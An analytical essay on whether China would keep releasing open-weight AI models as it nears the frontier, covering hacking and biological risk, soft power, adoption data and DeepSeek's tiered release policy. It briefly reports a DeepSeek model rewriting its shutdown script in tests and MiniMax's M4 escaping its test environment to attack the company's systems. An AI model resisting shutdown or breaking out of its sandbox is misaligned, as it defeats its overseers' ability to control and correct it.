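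The risk of hacking is a reason to delay a model's release, because software companies can repair flaws, and a model that is dangerous today may be much less dangerous after a year of repairs. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Societies can't repair their vulnerability to a new disease nearly as quickly, so biology gives a government a better reason never to publish a model. But the evidence that open models can already do serious harm is stronger for hacking.

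### Whether the harm comes home

The weakest of the four claims is that the releasing state would suffer more than it gained. A state could allow the release of a model that did great damage worldwide if most of the damage fell on other countries and most of the benefits went to the state itself.

A senior engineer at Zhipu, the company that makes GLM, gave Cheung and Wang a reason to think China has little to fear. Few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, the engineer said, and the United States, which does, has stronger models of its own. In *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 staff discussion at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, one participant put the cost of the hardware for Kimi K3 at a couple of million dollars. But attackers can rent the hardware, and AISI's figures suggest that a single attack costs tens of dollars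 or less. Cloud companies could turn away suspicious customers, though they would struggle to see what a private copy of a model was doing on a rented machine.

China also has many enemies and poorly secured computers. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk noted that hackers often get into Chinese government systems and that scammers in Myanmar want Chinese citizens' personal data. Her colleague Lily Ottinger thought Beijing would be less alarmed than Washington. The Chinese state has collected undisclosed software flaws for years, so it is used to a world where they are common, and it believes it has domestic insurgencies under control. Ottinger expected the crisis to come from abroad, when someone used a cyberattack to shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a partner country.

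This claim is therefore weak for ordinary cybercrime, which would hit many countries at once, so China would suffer only part of the damage. It is much stronger for an engineered pandemic, which would spread to the country that released the model no matter where the outbreak began.

### Censorship

Another possible motive for the Chinese government is to keep control over what models say about politics. Chinese developers train their models to avoid sensitive subjects or follow the official line on them, but anyone with the weights can train this behavior out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. According to its announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776*, the company identified about 300 subjects censored in China, collected some 40,000 prompts about them, and retrained the model to answer. It then published the new weights and reported that the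 model reasoned as well as before.

Uncensored open-weight models probably matter little to Beijing as long as the services that most Chinese people use stay filtered. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. Dissidents have to reach people to organise them, and the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese citizens check users' identities and monitor their posts. An uncensored model would not help dissidents avoid these controls. The best models also need expensive hardware, and China's rules on domestic AI services are already strict.

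Webster's argument is about mobilising people and is less convincing about private reading. Someone with a small uncensored model on a laptop can ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre without going online. But that person could use an American open model instead, so keeping Chinese models closed would achieve little.

Hacking may be a more serious political risk to Beijing than uncensored chatbots, so if it closes its models for political reasons, fear of leaks is the more likely cause. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, pointed out that China has never had a leak on the scale of WikiLeaks, and that many people with a few million dollars dislike its government. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported on the wealth of leading politicians' families, and Schneider says this changed how officials thought about letting the public read foreign news. A strong hacking model could expose far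 more than a few journalists did.

### Who expects Beijing to face the choice

In July 2026, after reports that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss limits, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that openness and security would become harder to combine as Chinese companies catch up with the leaders, because each release could put powerful abilities beyond Beijing's control (*Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, CNAS 2026). The Wire China, which first published the commentary, suggested in its introduction that limits "may now be necessary". CNAS predicts growing pressure but gives no date or level of capability at which Beijing would act.

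CNAS also warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models. If they restrict a safe model, its developer loses some business, but if they allow the release of a dangerous one, it ends up on computers all over the world.

Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, "China may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially in open form (Shen, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first gave it only to selected American organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself.

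The comparison with Mythos is imperfect because Anthropic, not a government, first restricted the model. Anthropic could also start with a few trusted users and add more later, which Moonshot could do only by keeping its model closed in the meantime.

ChinaTalk's staff considered what would happen if a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. In one scenario, the company publishes the weights because nobody in government has noticed that the model is different. In another, the state takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the company, and allows the public only a weakened version. Three of the four participants gave this second outcome a 15% chance. The participants disagreed about how much the government would know. Aqib Zakaria doubted that Chinese regulators test for hacking or biological abilities. Zhang agreed that the formal process doesn't cover them, but thought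 officials were close enough to the companies to know what was coming.

Their disagreement shows a gap in the security argument. A government convinced that it should never allow a certain kind of release can still allow one because it recognises the danger too late. Some Chinese scholars want rules that would make this less likely. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li for a list of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Such a list would still depend on someone testing each model before release. Read literally, it would also cover many models already public, since almost any good coding model can find some software flaws.

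### Whether defenders need the weights too

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Schneider suggested that strong models might cause only a brief disruption, because people will spend much more money on cleaning up systems than on attacking them. A bank or ministry can also run an open model privately to search its own code for flaws without showing the code to a foreign company. Cheung and Wang argue that openness serves Beijing's idea of security partly because the Chinese government and armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data.

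However, a state can give the weights to its own ministries and banks without giving them to everyone else. Defenders may do better with a closed model if it is several months ahead of the open ones. The reply is strongest for defenders whom nobody would put on a list of trusted users, such as small companies, volunteers who maintain free software, and governments that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to help. Even they need time to install patches, and an attacker needs to find only one system they missed. The reply is weaker still in biology, because a better vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software update.

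### Whether restraint achieves anything when a rival publishes

If an equally dangerous model is already available, keeping yours private protects nobody. Reflection used this reasoning when it decided to publish Beam. It judged Beam's biological risk by how much the model added to what other open models could do, and called the addition "immaterial".

This reply weakens the claim that rank doesn't matter. The harm from releasing a model depends on how far that model exceeds the best one already open. A country adds almost no harm by publishing a model that is worse than someone else's open model, however dangerous both are. The country with the best open model, currently China, adds the most. So the security argument applies more strongly to China than it would if American companies published their best models.

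The reasoning can also go wrong if everyone relies on it. Ten companies can each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully say that they added little, although together they have added a great deal. A leader that withholds its model also still gains time until a rival publishes one as strong. American companies have given defenders several months by keeping their models closed.

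### The predictions so far

Webster points out that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown ever since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the releases have continued. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped any of them. He still thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could change their minds.

The failed predictions are evidence against the view that Beijing would act early. They are weaker evidence against the view that it will act once models reach some threshold, because the government tests found that K3 was well below the best American models at hacking. But if proponents of the security view don't specify the threshold, they can always set it just above the latest release. They need to name a level at which an open release would prove them wrong. Mythos is the obvious candidate, since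 Witzke and ChinaTalk both use it.

That test may come soon. If open models are six to seven months behind at hacking, as Epoch AI estimated, an open equivalent of the April version of Mythos was due in October or November. It could take longer, because AISI cautions that we can't infer from the earlier gap whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. Beijing has started to prepare. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that in October China proposed export controls that would ban some AI hacking tools and restrict others, just as the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary published the next day, interpreted the proposal as Beijing's way of showing that it could stop the releases, although it was not doing so. If a Chinese company publishes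 a model with the hacking ability of Mythos and officials allow it, that will be strong evidence against the security view, at least as a forecast about hacking.

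## The view that a leader would keep giving models away

A free model can benefit a state in ways that don't appear in its maker's accounts. Analysts in China and the United States argue that the country whose models the world builds on gains influence abroad, and a lead could make that influence easier to win. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people use open models, people who want an open model usually pick the best one, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. A country that took the lead would then win more foreign users with each release than it had as a follower, and would lose more of them by stopping.

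### How a free model could bring influence

Developers who build on a model train it on their own data, write software around it and learn its weaknesses. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, switching to another family of models would involve rewriting code, retraining the adapted versions and moving the systems that run them. If switching takes enough work, developers will stay with the same family when its next version comes out, even if they have to pay for that version.

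Technical habits spread along with the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the ability to set technical standards. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, helped popularise mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token and is now standard in frontier models. Meinhardt and colleagues think models could also carry the Chinese state's political preferences to foreign users, unless somebody retrains them, as Perplexity did with R1.

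A state may also care about chips, which most AI developers don't sell. Jason Hsu makes this case in *America's AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, a commentary from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that if the best open models run best on Huawei's Ascend chips, their users will buy Huawei's chips. Versions of DeepSeek V4 already run on Ascend chips. Kotasthane and colleagues extend the argument to electricity, because more AI means more demand for power and China controls over 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. China earns money when a foreign data centre buys Chinese chips or panels, even though Moonshot doesn't.

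Free weights also appeal to governments that fear losing access, because nobody can switch them off. When Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, this both showed that the US government had a kill switch and helped Chinese developers of open models. Enrique Dans, writing for the think tank CEPA, observes that countries relying on closed American models must accept that Washington can change the terms at any time.

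Finally, free models reduce rivals' profits, and a lead would strengthen this effect. If the best model in the world were free, every closed rival would be selling something worse. But Kotasthane and colleagues expect the benefit to China to shrink as developers elsewhere publish strong models, because prices would then fall even without free Chinese models. Meta and Amazon have both since published strong models.

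### The same argument in two countries

Kotasthane and colleagues report that in 2025 Wu Yanjun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described "acquiring users through open source" as one of three pillars of DeepSeek's approach. Chinese diplomats present openness as a matter of fairness. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Beijing's international initiatives promote "equal rights to develop and use AI" in implicit contrast to American export controls.

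In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, an analysis for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Alex He thinks that open models let Beijing extend its AI ecosystem abroad, especially to countries without advanced AI of their own. A new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, serves the same aim. He also cites Liang Wenfeng's claim that DeepSeek loses little by being open, but predicts only that China will stay open "for now". He warns that if Chinese companies came close to leading, their incentives might shift from spreading the technology to protecting it. The analysis therefore supports the influence argument for a country that is catching up, but gives reason to doubt that the argument would hold for a leader.

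Americans were making the argument while Meta's Llama was still a leading open model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the military, had used Llama for military purposes, and a senior member of Congress called for restrictions. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* replied that many countries can't afford to train their own models and will build on open ones, so Washington should make sure the open models they use are American. The White House adopted part of this argument in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats open models as a strategic asset. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want it to go further by encouraging companies to use permissive licences. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was chief scientist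 at the Chinese company Baidu, has similar worries about closed American models, according to Gardels in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*.

Most of these Americans are worried about Chinese competition. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, from 2026, argues that restricting American open models would push the world towards Chinese ones without slowing China down. This is a reason to publish when a rival does, but it would be much weaker if the rival kept its models closed, since foreign developers couldn't switch to them.

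Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, comes closer to a general claim about leaders. Jamison writes that a country with a strategic technology can restrict access to it or spread it until the rest of the world depends on it, and that the second choice made America powerful. Jamison asks for wide access, but not specifically for open weights. The examples include operating systems and cloud computing, where American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon won customers worldwide with products they still controlled. Hsu does want open weights, "where safety allows", but not for every frontier model immediately. None of these American writers says that the leading companies should publish their best models as soon as they have them.

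### How widely people use Chinese open models

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models there and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the figures. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one download.

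Counts of model downloads can differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's total up to March at 942 million, but they left out several kinds of model, which probably explains part of the difference.

Other sources have data on how developers use the models. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, describes a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports one week of traffic on OpenRouter. Both articles appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that chooses figures flattering to China. However, the data came from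 elsewhere and agree with the other evidence.

| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Total downloads of about 1,500 language models | Up to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Base of new South Korean models | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | Ma |
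| Tokens on OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion | Chu |

The shares in the first row are low partly because individuals and groups with no clear location account for about half of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). The OpenRouter figures don't assign about 66 trillion of that week's tokens to either country. One cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, handled 41 trillion tokens, nearly half of the Chinese total.

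Scientific papers offer a better test, because authors usually name the model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for model names, then used trained classifiers to separate papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin focuses mainly on papers that used a single family of models, because their authors had to choose, whereas papers that compare many models tend to include all the well-known ones.

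In the first half of 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of those papers, 61% used a Chinese family, and 83% of that Chinese group used Qwen.

But much of this use was inside China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model 37.1% of the time in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used open models from outside China twice as often (18.5%). The split is approximate because Dunivin could establish the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Still, when a Chinese laboratory switches to Qwen, Beijing gains valuable independence from American suppliers but no influence abroad. The foreign share is small but growing fast; it was 0.3% in 2023.

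Commercial use is harder to measure. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*, found that American patent documents rarely mention Chinese open models, but that American companies use them in published research. Patents may miss much of the commercial use, because a company has little reason to name the model behind its customer service.

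### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's national AI programme builds Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it switched the latest version from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode (2025). Alibaba gave technical support, and says the model was trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of text in the region's languages. Meinhardt and colleagues think the choice could bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud business.

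Singapore has kept using Alibaba's Qwen for at least one later version of Sea-Lion, described in AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, but it doesn't rely on Alibaba alone. IMDA, the government agency for media and technology, also lists Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as foundations for Sea-Lion. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* gives a total of four foundations. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, the programme could continue with the others.

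Malaysia's government denies involvement in the AI project that is often cited as a second national programme. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips by 2026 and that DeepSeek would provide a model. The government distanced itself from the statement a day later (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). The trade ministry then said that the project was private and not part of any national programme (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025). According to Developing Telecoms, the project at its launch consisted of a Malaysian company running DeepSeek on a server with eight Huawei chips.

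The chips probably caused the trouble, because the United States was trying to limit the spread of Huawei's hardware at the time, and a government can download DeepSeek without announcing it. Free models may help to sell Chinese chips, but the sale is public and the United States can pressure the buyer.

### What leverage remains after the download

Beijing can influence a government that has downloaded a Chinese model only through things that government still needs.

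Kotasthane and colleagues compare AI with solar panels, whose export China never restricted despite dominating the market, because its manufacturers profited from selling them everywhere. They think AI users are easier to lock in than solar panel owners, since software needs updates and support. A downloaded model keeps working, as a panel does, but it falls behind within months, so its users will want the next version.

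The threat to withhold the next version is stronger the longer users would have to wait for a substitute, a wait that Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay. If other countries' open models catch up within a few months, China would lose its users and gain nothing. If catching up takes 12 to 18 months, China could bargain, especially with developing countries that had built on its models. At present the wait would be short, because a country that lost access to new Chinese models could switch to an American one, Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka's figures put about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models reached Ergo's level 84 days before they reached Kimi's.

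A longer lead would increase this leverage, but Beijing could use it only by threatening to stop releasing models. A state that intended to publish its best models forever, whatever foreign governments did, would have goodwill but no threat to make. So for a state that wants bargaining power, free release makes most sense as a stage before restricting access.

Developers have also proved willing to switch models. Lambert and Brand found that 44% of new adapted models were based on Llama in August 2024, but only 11% by February 2026. The share based on European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58% to 4% in about two years. Chinese labs began by building on Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, but within little more than two years they no longer depended on it. By releasing Llama, Meta helped its future competitors, and the US government gained no lasting influence over them.

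This record weakens the claim that users stay, and Kotasthane and colleagues agree that China hasn't yet achieved real lock-in. But if users leave as soon as a developer falls behind or stops publishing, a state that values them has to keep releasing good models. Its influence would be real, but would last only while it released a new model every few months.

Licences add little, since those for Qwen3 and R1 impose very few legal obligations, although a commentary from CEPA warns that companies using Chinese open models accept such obligations. Moonshot's licence for K2 also required very large businesses to credit the model. A developer could attach stricter terms to its next model, but could hardly impose them on copies that people already have.

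Cloud contracts create a stronger tie. Huawei has sold DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa, and a customer there depends on Huawei for servers and support. That dependence comes from the cloud service and would be at least as strong with a closed model. A Chinese model can also create demand for American hardware, as when an American company hosts Kimi on Nvidia chips. Hsu's own advice to Washington is to make the best open models run best on American and allied chips, which would make little sense if models always created demand for their own country's hardware.

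Two other supposed benefits of openness are really benefits of a closed service. Jamison argues that more users give a developer more data and feedback, but the developer of a downloaded model doesn't see what people do with it. A state that wanted to shape what foreigners read would also do better with a closed model, which users can't retrain.

### Whether the free model has to be the best one

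Cheap access through an API would win many of the same users as publishing the weights. OpenRouter's users all send their requests to someone else's servers, and most don't need the weights. Publishing a model helps keep its price low, but a state could subsidise access instead, and Luong notes that Beijing already does this for some models. But an API would not satisfy a government that fears being cut off. After June 2026, such a government has good reason to insist on holding the weights.

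A state may not need to give away its strongest models for its models to be widely used. Among models on Hugging Face whose size is listed, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. Lambert and Brand excluded many small specialised models and still found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models of Moonshot, OpenAI, Nvidia and three other developers combined.

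Alibaba is the best evidence that a company can hold back its flagship and still attract developers worldwide. It built the largest following of any open developer while usually keeping its Max models closed, and Singapore chose a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, much smaller than Alibaba's largest. Downloads understate what flagships contribute, though, because a few hosting companies can serve a large model to many people. Flagships also bring most of the prestige. R1 and Kimi K3 convinced foreigners that China could compete at the frontier, which no collection of small models would have done.

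How good the free model has to be depends on what rivals give away. Suppose a country's best private model is a year ahead of the best open model from any other country. The leading country could publish a six-month-old model and still offer the best open model in the world. Developers who always want the best open model would choose it, and foreign ministries would have a model they could keep. The state would have to release its newest model only if a rival's open models were nearly as good. When American companies publish stronger open models, they therefore make it harder for China to hold back its best models without losing users.

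## The view that leaders will release in tiers

The fourth view is that most leaders will end up between fully open and fully closed. They will publish models that rivals can already match, hold back the ones rivals can't, and publish more as rivals catch up. For example, a country might publish a six-month-old model and keep its newest one private.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) expected Washington to be torn between promoting open models and protecting its lead. In *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, they suggested that the US government might therefore encourage companies to open models up to certain levels of capability and guard the most advanced ones as national security assets. OpenAI did roughly this voluntarily a month later, when it published the small gpt-oss models and kept its flagships closed.

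Özcan and colleagues recommend that developers hold back whatever they can't show to be safe, whereas a government protecting its lead would hold back whatever its rivals lack. For models that are useful to science but risky, they suggest letting only vetted researchers download the weights, as medical archives such as UK Biobank do with their data, or letting people experiment with a model without receiving its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without those models.

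### Where the motives agree

The case for releasing in tiers is that it suits the company, the security official and the diplomat at once. When free models from other countries already offer some of a new model's abilities, the leader can release those abilities with little downside. The company loses little revenue because customers can get them elsewhere, the added danger is small because attackers can too, and foreign developers keep building on the country's models. The leader has more reason to hold back abilities that nobody else has, since they earn the most money and could do the most new damage. Foreign developers will accept a free model without them if it is still the best free one.

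The motives conflict over abilities that the best closed model has and the best open model lacks. To win developers worldwide, a free model has to be at least slightly better than every other free model, so its maker has to release some of these abilities, which are also new to attackers. A workable tier system needs a rule for such cases, and DeepSeek has now written one.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

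On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage the most serious risks from its models. The company repeated its commitment to open weights, but it will no longer assume it should publish every model it launches.

DeepSeek releases models through two channels, its own website and API, and downloadable weights. Each now needs its own approval, so a model that passes for the hosted service does not automatically pass for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company assesses each model for four kinds of risk:

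- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission

For each of these, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. The answer to the last question often differs by channel, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the downloaded weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will therefore leave those filters out when testing every model it plans to open.

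A provider's filters can make a large difference to test results. DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to examine a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results in late November. One test measured how often a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The model did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. A company that tested only its hosted service would have seen the lower figure.

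DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns it one of three levels. It rates each kind of risk separately, because a model with an average overall score may still lead in one dangerous area. The table follows the account of the policy in 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. A "red line" is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

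| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how near the risk comes to a red line; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication; completed tests without server-side filters, and consideration of a staged release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
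| L3 | At or above the frontier | An analysis showing that the remaining risk is safely below the red line, with the margin recorded internally; approval by the ethics committee |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the people who test a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not go ahead, and can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

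The testers must also record how much danger the model adds, both by itself and combined with earlier releases. The combined figure should show when releases that each add little danger add up to a lot.

### One model on two dates

DeepSeek's levels depend on how a model compares with its rivals, so a model's level can change while the model stays the same. For example, DeepSeek might finish a model called X in March and reconsider it in September. The scores below are invented.

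| Date and risk area | X | Strongest open rival | Strongest closed rival | Level of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, hacking | 70 | 60 | 68 | L3 |
| March, biology | 50 | 55 | 65 | L1 |
| September, hacking | 70 | 75 | 85 | L1 |
| September, biology | 50 | 62 | 75 | L1 |

In March, X is the best hacking model in the world. One L3 rating is enough to trigger the strictest test, so X faces it despite a modest score in biology. DeepSeek could still sell access through its API if X passed the separate API assessment, but it could publish the weights only after documenting a safe margin below the red line for hacking.

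By September a rival has published an open model that scores 75. X can do as much damage as before, but it is now L1, so DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment. If the closed rival alone had improved, X would have fallen to L2 and would have needed the committee's approval. An American company that launches a better closed model can therefore make it easier for DeepSeek to publish an open one.

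This design follows Reflection's reasoning when it published Beam, that a model adds little danger if attackers already have one as strong. The design suits hacking better than biology, where few new defences appear in six months.

The design also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for others. Once one company publishes a strong hacking model, DeepSeek can treat anything slightly weaker as L1, and so could any other company that adopted the same rule. The requirement to record cumulative risk partly limits this.

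The rule would always apply to a company that took the lead. A follower's new model is usually weaker than some closed rival in each area, but the world's strongest model at hacking would be L3 until a rival caught up. ChinaTechNews warns that DeepSeek may keep its most capable models on its own servers and leave foreign users with earlier or less risky ones.

L3 still allows DeepSeek to publish the best model in the world on the day it launches, if its staff conclude that the risk is far enough below the red line. ChinaTechNews notes that they will rely on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the margin. So we know when the company will review a model most closely, but not what level of danger would stop a release.

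### Holding back an ability

A developer can also publish its flagship model with some of its abilities removed. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company took material about cyberattacks out of the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

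Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Despite the removal, anyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro got a far better hacking model than the previous one. The removal may matter more than that fraction suggests, because it doubled the points the model misses on the test, from 9.5 to 19, and the tasks it lost may be the hardest and most dangerous. But most hacking ability comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer can remove instructions for attacks much more easily than it can remove the skill of reading code and noticing flaws.

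MiniMax has gone further by making two versions of M4, a flagship model with 2.74 trillion weights that it launched on 3 December. MiniMax calls M4 the most intelligent model it has ever trained. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), the company reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that these institutions must be Chinese.

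MiniMax had alarming test results to act on. M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. It found many serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source software and wrote repairs for them. It also combined several flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened. MiniMax has a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but reporting the last result meant admitting a weakness in its own security.

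*MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* (Paul, 2026) reports that MiniMax places M4 at the front of Chinese and open models but acknowledges that it trails the leading closed models from abroad. MiniMax held back abilities that no open model offered, though closed rivals may well have had them, so M4 belongs to the middle range where the motives conflict. Money is unlikely to be the main reason for holding them back, because MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, about a fifth of what Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.

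Alibaba divides its models by size instead. It kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, then opened a much smaller model from the same series, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December. Dividing models by size protects revenue well but safety only roughly, because a small model can be unusually good at one dangerous task. DeepSeek's separate assessment of each risk would catch such a model.

### How a delay can grow

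The simplest way to release a model in tiers is to stagger access over time. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights after its own staff and outside testers have checked the model, which it hopes will take weeks.

A short delay can be a sensible precaution. OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for safety reasons and released them in August. But even a 12-day delay noticeably widens the gap between open and closed models. Raschka found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights, 12 days after launch. If Moonshot had released them at launch, the gap would have been 52 days, almost a fifth smaller. A three-month wait would have made it about 140 days, and Moonshot could still have said that it opened all its flagships.

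Outsiders would find it hard to notice such a change, because each delay can have a reasonable explanation and a company can make the next one a few weeks longer. They also can't see how long a finished model waited before its launch. If a company announces a date in advance, they can check whether it meets that date. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November and delivered them that day. MiniMax had set no date for M4's weights when it launched the model.

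### Whether the tiers will hold

DeepSeek wrote its policy, appoints the ethics committee that enforces it, and can change both. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, and the published policy gives no outsider the power to stop a release. 刘 doubts whether companies in such a competitive industry will keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. Meta's record supports that doubt. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework, though the framework had not committed Meta to publishing one.

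DeepSeek has promised slightly more than that. The document accompanying each new model must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and explain why DeepSeek decided to publish it. Anyone can see if this statement is missing, and if its reasoning is poor, outside testers can run their own checks on the weights, though only after publication.

Commercial pressure may make the strictest tier, L3, more durable. A model reaches L3 when it matches or beats everything its rivals sell, which is also when keeping it closed earns the most. A company that wanted to close its best model for profit could cite safety, and nobody outside could tell the difference. Commercial pressure does threaten the promise to publish the model once the danger has passed.

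Users may also restore what a developer took out. *Beyond the Binary* describes doubts about whether unlearning can survive deliberate retraining. Leaving material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, is probably more robust, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. But someone with the weights can teach the model the missing material, much of which is public, and a model that already programs well should learn it quickly. Retraining a model with trillions of weights is expensive for a lone criminal, but a foreign intelligence service could afford it.

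If MiniMax limited M4's hacking abilities with filters on its servers, the published weights will still contain those abilities. If it changed the weights instead, users will have to do some retraining to recover them. DeepSeek's tests without filters would detect the abilities in the first case but might miss them in the second, because the tests don't measure what the model could do after a week of further training.

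The evidence that fits this view least well comes from the companies that actually lead. If leaders open what their rivals already match, Anthropic should have opened Claude Fable 5 by now, because anyone can download Amazon's Ergo, which has the same score on Raschka's scale, but Anthropic hasn't. OpenAI fits the view better, though it waited more than five years between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. The recent examples of tiers come mainly from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, which all trail the frontier and have long depended on openness to attract users. These examples show how an open company might behave as it approaches the lead, but not that a company used to selling closed models would start to open its older ones.

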